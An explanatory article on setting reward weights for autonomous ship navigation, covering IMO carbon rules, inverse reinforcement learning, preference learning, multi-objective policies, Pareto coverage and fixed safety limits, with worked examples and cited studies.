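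The IMO's carbon intensity rating grades most cargo ships on their CO2 emissions per unit of carrying capacity and mile sailed. A ship graded E, or D three times in a row, needs a plan for improvement. The rating is one of a set of measures meant to cut carbon intensity by at least 40% between 2008 and 2030, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). At that meeting, the committee adopted the reduction factors for 2027 to 2030.

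A ship could increase a reward based on this ratio by sailing unnecessary miles. Suppose the example ship sails 240 miles at 12 knots, then waits 20 hours at anchor. Its main engine burns 20 tonnes of fuel on the passage, and its generators burn 0.1 tonnes an hour for the full 40 hours, or 4 tonnes. The ship emits a total of 75.6 tonnes of CO2, or 315 kilograms per mile. If it spends two of the waiting hours sailing 24 miles in a loop, its emissions rise to 81.9 tonnes but its ratio falls to 310 kilograms per mile. A designer should therefore put total emissions in the reward and use the rating only as a limit.

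The IMO Net-Zero Framework would add a global price on emissions. It would set a target for emissions per unit of energy, counted from fuel production onwards, and financially penalise ships that miss it (LISCR, *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary*, 2025). IMO members approved a draft in April 2025 but postponed its adoption that October.

The IMO committee again deferred adopting the decarbonization rules on 4 December 2026. Its two weeks of talks produced a three-page outline but no legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, which was mainly to the financial parts. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still backed the core design. The committee will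 return to the subject on 8 April 2027 and again in October.

Gao (2026) writes in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that, under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030. The price they would set is unclear. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the draft framework had two levels of target, and the charge depended on which one a ship missed. The outline starts with a single level and doesn't specify the new targets. It would also let companies invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into a fund, and those investments might earn a return. If so, missing the target could cost a company much less than the headline price, and the corresponding weight on emissions would be smaller.

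Industry-wide emissions targets don't set a weight, because they don't determine how much fuel one ship should burn on one voyage. Zhang and colleagues cite a 50% cut in shipping emissions by 2050 as motivation for their reward. The IMO set that target in its initial strategy of 2018 and replaced it in 2023 with net-zero emissions by or around 2050.

### Inferring weights from recorded voyages

Prices leave gaps, and experienced mariners already make these trade-offs every day. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be best. For the example ship, this means running the best-speed formula backwards. If *k* is the value of an hour in tonnes of fuel, then

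$$k = \frac{v^3}{864}.$$

A crew that chooses 12 knots appears to value an hour at 2 tonnes. This estimate rises with the cube of speed, so a speed recorded 10% too high makes the value of time 33% too high. Ship-tracking data records speed over ground, so a following current alone could cause an error of that size.

The method assumes that the crew chose freely, knew what they were doing and cared about the terms in the designer's formula. Suppose the berth opens 20 hours after departure, but the crew sail at 15 knots, arrive after 16 hours and anchor for four. If the recorded voyage ends at the anchorage, the formula gives each hour saved a value of 3.9 tonnes of fuel, or about \$4,100. The four hours saved were worth nothing, because the ship had to wait for the berth. A policy trained on the inferred weight would also sail at 15 knots and burn 31.3 tonnes instead of 20, wasting about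 \$11,800.

Crews may hurry because a port serves ships in order of arrival, or because their contract requires it, so a designer who infers weights from their voyages may overestimate how much they value arriving early. The designer can avoid part of this error by recording when the berth became free and treating the berth, rather than the anchorage, as the end of each voyage. Rushing would then look like either a mistake or a response to something missing from the formula, but the designer couldn't tell which from the data alone.

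Some weights are difficult or impossible to estimate from recorded voyages. Every completed voyage earns the same undiscounted total for progress, so any progress weight fits the data equally well. Collisions are too rare to estimate their weight directly. A designer would have to infer it from the distances at which ships pass each other, which requires knowing how much each extra half-mile lowers the risk.

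Knox and colleagues note that traditional methods learn only the weights, so the designer still has to choose the terms. A neural network can learn the terms too, but there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the right reward. Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly where safety is at stake, and suggest using their eight checks as a partial test.

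### Asking people to choose between two voyages

A designer can show people two voyages and ask which is better, instead of copying what crews do. Suppose an operator compares three speeds for the example voyage and considers only fuel and time.

| Choice | What it implies about the value of an hour |
|---|---|
| 12 knots over 11 | More than 1.76 t |
| 12 knots over 13 | Less than 2.26 t |

Two answers already narrow the value to a range of half a tonne. Real answers are less consistent, especially when the options are close, so learning algorithms usually treat them as probabilities. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring voyage *A* to voyage *B* is

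$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_A-G_B)}},$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns. If a person values an hour at 2 tonnes and each tonne counts as one point, 12 knots beats 11 by 0.44 points. The model then predicts that this person will choose 12 knots only 61% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward until its predictions fit the answers, and close comparisons need many answers.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) extends this to several objectives. The teacher compares two short stretches of behaviour under a given set of weights and says which is better, or that neither is. The algorithm learns a separate reward for each objective from these answers, then trains one policy that takes the weights as an input.

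The method therefore learns how to measure each objective and leaves the choice of weights to someone else. It would help with something hard to put into a formula, such as whether a turn is clear enough for another watchkeeper to notice, but an owner would still have to decide how much fuel that clarity is worth. The questions are also hard to answer, because a person has to judge which manoeuvre would be better under given weights, say 0.7 for fuel and 0.3 for safety, rather than pick the one they prefer.

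Mu and colleagues prove that training on a learned reward leads to the best policy if that reward perfectly matches the teacher's preferences. They tested the method on benchmark tasks, on energy management and on highway driving, but not on ships. In energy management and highway driving, it outperformed a version trained on the true reward. With perfect training, the learned reward could at best match the true one, so the advantage must come from easier training or from chance. They also say the method finds policies across the whole Pareto front, but it combines the objectives with linear weights, which miss deterministic policies in the front's concave parts.

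Short clips would be a particular problem for ships because a ten-minute clip of a turn shows neither the arrival time nor the fuel burned. People would need to see those figures beside the track. People are also unlikely to have a reliable sense of the difference between a collision risk of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so their preferences are a poor basis for setting the collision price.

### Whose preferences count

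With all these methods, someone has to decide whose money or judgement goes into the reward. For cars, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and society at large, and expect the importance of each to vary by region. They suggest either separate rewards for different settings or one reward that takes the setting as an input.

A ship's owner and its charterer (the company that hires it) often want different speeds. Under a *time charter*, the charterer pays for fuel and a daily rate, so it gains from any saving on fuel or hire. Under a *voyage charter*, the owner receives a fixed sum for carrying the cargo and usually pays for the fuel. The crew care about their safety and sleep, and the crew of another vessel want the ship to turn early and clearly. Coastal states bear much of the damage from spills and exhaust but are not parties to the contract, so they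 depend on regulation for protection. Under the MASS Code, the master remains responsible for the ship, although someone else may have written its reward.

A voyage charter can give the owner a financial reason to hurry even when no berth is free. Many of these contracts require the ship to sail without delay. They also allow a fixed time for loading and unloading, after which the charterer pays *demurrage*, a charge for keeping the ship longer. This time often starts counting when the ship arrives and reports ready, even if it then has to wait for a berth.

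Suppose the example ship's berth opens 30 hours after departure and each hour of waiting earns the owner \$1,000 in demurrage.

| Speed | Wait | Fuel | Fuel and carbon cost | Demurrage | Owner's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | None | 8.9 t | \$9,300 | \$0 | \$9,300 |
| 9.4 knots | 4 h 25 min | 12.2 t | \$12,800 | \$4,400 | \$8,400 |

The owner gains about \$900 by hurrying, but the ship emits 37% more CO2 and reaches the berth no earlier. Even a full carbon price of \$90 doesn't prevent this. A reward that exactly matched the owner's accounts would therefore teach the ship to hurry and then wait for the berth.

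Counting every party's gains and losses, as Knox and colleagues propose, removes the incentive. Demurrage is a cost to the charterer and income to the owner, so it cancels out, and 8 knots is the cheaper speed. Buying a carbon allowance also transfers money, from the company to the seller, but the emissions do real damage, so the reward should include an estimate of that damage instead of the allowance price. If that estimate were \$190 per tonne of CO2, the best speed in the earlier example without a deadline would fall from 9.4 to 8.6 knots.

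The owner and charterer can also add a *virtual arrival* clause to the contract. Under this clause, they agree on when the ship would have arrived at its normal speed and calculate demurrage from that time. The ship can then slow down without the owner losing demurrage, and the two companies can share the fuel saving. The owner is now better off financially at 8 knots, so a reward based on the owner's accounts no longer conflicts with the climate objective on this voyage.

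## Training for many weightings at once

Training builds a set of reward weights into a policy, and those weights go out of date. Before any carbon cost, the best speed for the example voyage is 12.1 knots at Rotterdam's 2025 fuel price and 10.4 knots at the November 2026 price. A terminal may also bring a berth slot forward, and a master may want wider margins in a crowded strait than in mid-ocean. Retraining for each change is slow. Pathare's policy for a simulated truck took about 30 hours to train for 750,000 steps on a data-centre graphics processor. A ship's operator would also have to test every new policy before using it.

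The alternative is to train for many weightings in advance and let the operator choose one later.

### A set of policies

A designer can train several policies that together cover the Pareto front and store them all. Evenly spaced weights are a wasteful way to do this, because neighbouring weights often lead to nearly the same policy. A method called linear support chooses the weights as it goes:

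1. Train a policy at each extreme.
2. Find the *corner weights*, where neighbouring policies tie for the best score.
3. Estimate how much a new policy could improve on the tie at each corner weight, and train one where the estimate is highest.
4. Discard any policy that another dominates, and repeat from step 2.

Between the extremes, the loss from reusing an old policy is always greatest at a corner weight, so the method only needs to check the corner weights there.

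On the example voyage, suppose the first two policies sail at 10 and 14 knots. They tie when an hour is worth 1.94 tonnes of fuel. The best speed at that value is 11.9 knots, which saves the equivalent of 1.7 tonnes over either policy. Adding a third policy at that speed creates new ties at 1.51 and 2.49 tonnes, and a fourth policy would save less than half a tonne at either. Three policies therefore come within 1% of the best result for any value of an hour between 1.2 and 3.1 tonnes. This holds in calm, empty water, but a ship in traffic would probably need more policies.

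### One policy that takes the weights as an input

The other approach trains a single *weight-conditioned* policy, which receives the weights along with its observations of the ship and its surroundings. The small boat that Meyer and colleagues trained in 2019 worked this way, with one adjustable weight. A typical training loop with PPO has five steps:

1. Draw a random set of weights at the start of each voyage.
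2. Let the policy act, given the current state and those weights.
3. Record the reward for each objective separately, together with the weights.
4. Estimate each action's advantage on each objective, multiply by the recorded weights and add the results.
5. Update the policy to make actions with a positive total more likely, then start again with new weights.

Suppose a turn has an advantage of +5 for clearance and −5 for fuel. If the clearance weight is 0.8 and the fuel weight is 0.2, the weighted total is +3, so training makes the turn more likely. Reversing the weights changes the total to −3 and makes the turn less likely. Because the policy receives the weights as input, it learns to favor the turn under the first weighting and avoid it under the second.

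A policy trained for many weightings differs from the routing policy of Vaidheeswaran and colleagues, which handles many pairs of ports but has one fixed balance of objectives. Users don't have to set the weights by hand. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes software that turns a user's preferences and the robot's current surroundings into weights for a policy that accepts different weightings.

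A single network may struggle to serve conflicting objectives. In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network that takes the objective weights and generates the parameters of a separate policy for each weighting. They blend these with a shared set of parameters because training was unstable with the generated ones alone.

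Weighted sums can also make the policy switch abruptly between extremes, as in the earlier three-policy example. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) attributes this to the sum's tendency to select only the corner points of the front.

Kubo and colleagues replace the sum with a smoothed rule that mainly penalizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the best average scores under this rule change gradually with the weights. In the three-policy example, with almost no smoothing, a fuel weight of 0.7 would give average scores of 7 for fuel saving and 3 for clearance. But those averages would again come from mixing the two extremes, so some voyages could still have very little clearance.

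### Measuring how much of the front is covered

Researchers usually report one or more of three measures:

- **Hypervolume** is the area (or volume, with three objectives) between the front and a deliberately poor reference point. Larger is better.
- **Sparsity** is the average squared gap between neighbouring solutions. Smaller is better.
- **Expected utility** takes the best-scoring policy in the set for each of many weightings and averages those scores.

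With a reference point of a 25-hour voyage that burns 25 tonnes, constant speeds of 10, 12 and 13 knots give a hypervolume of 33.5. Removing the 13-knot voyage lowers it to 31.1, while removing the 12-knot voyage lowers it to 19.6. The measure gives more weight to solutions in the middle of the front, and its value depends on the reference point the researcher chooses.

None of the three measures tests whether the policy's behavior matches the weights it is given. Expected utility, for example, assumes that someone always picks the best policy for each weighting.

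### A heavy truck in highway traffic

The closest road counterpart to the ship's problem is Pathare's simulated 44-tonne electric truck, which drives 3 kilometres along a three-lane highway. It can change lanes, adjust its speed or adjust its gap to the vehicle ahead. The reward has three parts, all in euros:

- **Safety:** €4.41 for reaching the target, minus €1,000 for a collision
- **Time:** minus €50 per hour for the driver
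- **Energy:** minus €0.50 per kilowatt-hour

Every part of the reward is measured in money, so equal weights reproduce the listed prices, and doubling the energy weight has the same effect as doubling the price of electricity.

Pathare combined the two approaches by training one weight-conditioned policy and using linear support to decide which weights to train it on. Training took a million steps for each level of traffic. Pathare then tested 500 weightings, with five runs each, and kept only the non-dominated ones that had no collisions. The ranges in the last three columns cover weightings that reached the target in every run.

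| Nearby vehicles | Weightings kept | Always arrived | Speed | Energy cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 17 | 19.0–23.0 m/s | €1.63–2.35 | €2.20–1.80 |
| 7 | 22 | 11 | 19.4–22.1 m/s | €1.78–2.16 | €2.15–1.85 |
| 13 | 17 | 5 | 18.4–20.5 m/s | €1.63–1.84 | €2.17–1.95 |

On the empty road, the fastest setting costs 44% more in energy than the slowest and 18% less in driver time. In the heaviest traffic, these differences shrink to 13% and 10% because other vehicles limit the truck's speed. The fast settings also use more energy than they should. At a steady 23 metres per second, the paper's formula gives an energy cost of about €1.86, but the policy's was €2.35.

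Many of the settings on these fronts are useless. With 13 vehicles nearby, the vehicle failed to arrive in at least one run under 12 of the 17 settings. On the empty road, under two settings, it crept at less than 2 metres per second and covered less than 400 metres before time ran out. Those two settings count as non-dominated because they use so little energy. The reward function encourages creeping because it puts the arrival reward and the collision penalty in the same "safety" objective, so lowering the weight on safety also lowers the reward for arriving. If all the remaining weight is on energy, creeping scores better than arriving once the safety weight falls below about a quarter, and discounting raises that threshold.

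The evidence on collisions is limited. A truck that crashes on 10% of trips has a 59% chance of completing five trips without a crash, so some unsafe settings probably passed the test.

Pathare also measured how well the weights select a policy. In medium traffic, after 500,000 steps, the best available policy for each of 50 test weightings scored 0.34 on average, while the policy each weighting produced scored −0.30. For some weightings, then, the network had learned a better policy than the one it used.

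### Whether the weight input controls behaviour

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) study that gap in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They call a policy *controllable* if changing its weights changes its behaviour in the intended way. To measure this, they run the policy with many weightings and calculate the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always brings a lower return.

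The study compared a weight-conditioned version of PPO with two versions that do not receive the weights as input, using three video games with 30 weightings each. For each method and game, it trained 30 agents and tested the one that performed best. The table shows the correlations for the weight-conditioned policy.

| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
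| Tetris | Combos: 0.87 | Fast drops: 0.73 | Rotation: 0.70 |
| Snake | Food: −0.16 | Corpses: −0.66 | Death: 0.96 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | Death: 0.52 | Experience: 0.74 | Towers: 0.06 |

Six of the nine inputs worked as intended, two had no clear effect, and one did the opposite of what was intended, which the team suspects was due to a fault in the reward design. A ship with the same fault would burn more fuel as its operator raised the fuel weight.

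The usual measures did not reveal these failures. In Snake, ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights, had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned policy (1.17 against 1.02) and a slightly higher expected utility. This weakens the evidence for the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Kubo and colleagues, since both teams report higher hypervolume than earlier methods as a main result.

Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so an input that saves only one kilogram of fuel per setting could score a perfect 1. With three objectives, even an ideal policy can score below 1, because the return on one objective also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two. The test is still easy to run for a ship. A designer could run the same set of voyages at each fuel weight and check that fuel use falls every time the weight rises. Meyer and colleagues' boat would pass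 a similar test, since its average distance from the path grew with every cut in the path weight.

Changing the weight input in the middle of a run can also change the policy's behavior. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the Tetris weights halfway through a game to reward only rotation, the policy began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory.

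### Menus of routes

Ship routing software already offers planners a choice of trade-offs, usually without reinforcement learning. An *evolutionary algorithm* starts with many complete voyage plans, combines and randomly alters them, keeps the ones that no other plan dominates, and repeats. This produces a set of routes for one voyage and one weather forecast, so the software has to search again for the next voyage.

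*Learning-based Pareto-optimum routing of ships incorporating uncertain meteorological and oceanographic forecasts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind for a container ship crossing the North Pacific. Each plan is a list of waypoints with an engine speed for each. A neural network learns from cases in which a new plan dominated its parent, so the search relies less on chance. Over twelve monthly voyages, the system's plans used on average about 2.5% less fuel and took about 2% less time than those of five other evolutionary algorithms. A search took about five minutes on a laptop.

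Their January results include three plans, averaged over 20 weather forecasts. The fuel figures appear to be in tonnes.

| Plan | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 169.9 h | 1,132 t |
| Balanced | 195.8 h | 887 t |
| Least fuel | 214.5 h | 855 t |

Switching from the fastest plan to the balanced one saves 9.5 tonnes per extra hour, while switching from the balanced plan to the slowest saves only 1.7 tonnes per extra hour. An operator who values an hour at 2 tonnes should pick the balanced plan, and one who values it at 1.3 tonnes should pick the slowest. A planner can see this from the menu of plans without choosing a weight.

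The fastest plans may not be achievable. The fastest one averages at least 26 knots, but the ship's service speed is 23.8 knots. If the fuel figures are in tonnes, that plan also requires about 40% more power than the engine's listed 28,710 kilowatts.

Mahmoodi, Böling and Vettor (2026), in *Ensemble-based ship weather multi-objective route optimization*, argue that operators need a single route they can act on rather than a set to choose from. They give fuel a weight of 0.5, punctuality 0.4 and smooth steering 0.1, and leave Pareto fronts to future work. Their search, which also evolves a population of routes, plans voyages for a cruise ship under 50 possible versions of the weather. They keep the weights fixed and vary how cautiously the search treats those versions.

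| What the search minimises | Fuel, Corfu to Trieste | Fuel, Las Palmas to Cape Town |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 73.6 t | 474.1 t |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 76.2 t | 485.6 t |
| Average of the worst 5% | 76.4 t | 490.5 t |
| Worst case | 82.2 t | 505.3 t |

Every route arrived within half an hour of its schedule. On the long voyage, the extra fuel used by the more cautious routes could be due to chance. Mahmoodi and colleagues repeated the average-cost search 30 times, and fuel use averaged 492 tonnes with a standard deviation of 16 tonnes, half the gap between the first and last rows. On the short voyage, the standard deviation was only 2.4 tonnes, so the difference there is probably real. The worst 5% of 50 weather versions is only two or three versions, which is very little data for estimating a rare storm.

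### Hours ahead and minutes away

A menu of routes suits route planning because the planner has time to read it and the options differ in ways that matter to the company. The January plans differ by up to 277 tonnes of fuel and almost two days. The planner can inspect each route on a chart, ask the port about the berth, and choose another route when a new forecast arrives.

When avoiding another ship, an operator has much less time to choose and much less fuel to save. In the crossing example, a five-minute search would take more than a fifth of the time before the closest approach, and the five responses differ by at most half a tonne of fuel. The options also change while the operator is reading them. Switching from one manoeuvre to another could produce the succession of small turns that Rule 8 warns against. The policy should therefore make these decisions itself, using weights or limits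 that people set before the voyage.

### A dial that turns safety down

If safety is one of the adjustable weights, an operator who is running late can reduce it. The operator sees the fuel or time saved on every voyage, but the added risk may not cause a collision for years. The operator also cannot tell from a safety weight of 0.2 how many collisions to expect.

Operators who can't change the safety weight can still make the ship pass closer to other vessels by raising the fuel weight. Doubling the fuel weight halves the fuel the policy will burn for the same extra clearance, so an operator who only wanted to reflect a higher fuel price would also get closer passes. Software that adjusts the weights automatically could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

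A safer design fixes the safety limit and the traffic rules, and lets the operator adjust only the balance between time and fuel. The operator does this by setting one number, how many tonnes of fuel an hour is worth. Mahmoodi and colleagues similarly require routes to avoid waves above 6 metres and winds above 20 metres per second, whatever the weights on fuel and punctuality.

In Pathare's truck study, collision avoidance is only partly independent of the weights. A filter blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small, whatever the weights, and removing it left fewer collision-free policies on the Pareto front. But the filter covers only lane changes, and the collision penalty still shrinks as the safety weight falls.

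A fixed limit has to hold at each setting separately. Suppose a designer trains one policy across all the values that might be placed on an hour, and limits time spent within half a mile of another ship to one minute per voyage, averaged across all settings. The policy could meet this limit by spending no time that close at three-quarters of the settings and four minutes per voyage at the quarter that most favor saving fuel. With the Lagrangian method, the designer can prevent this by giving each setting its own multiplier.

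A master may have good reason to want more clearance than the limit requires, for example in fog or near fishing boats. The control could let the master widen the margin but never reduce it below the limit. It would also need a maximum, because very wide margins can keep a ship from reaching its target, as happened with the simulated boats.

Each setting also needs its own safety test. If one policy needs about 27,600 collision-free voyages, as estimated earlier, ten settings need about 276,000. This is a good reason to offer only a few settings.
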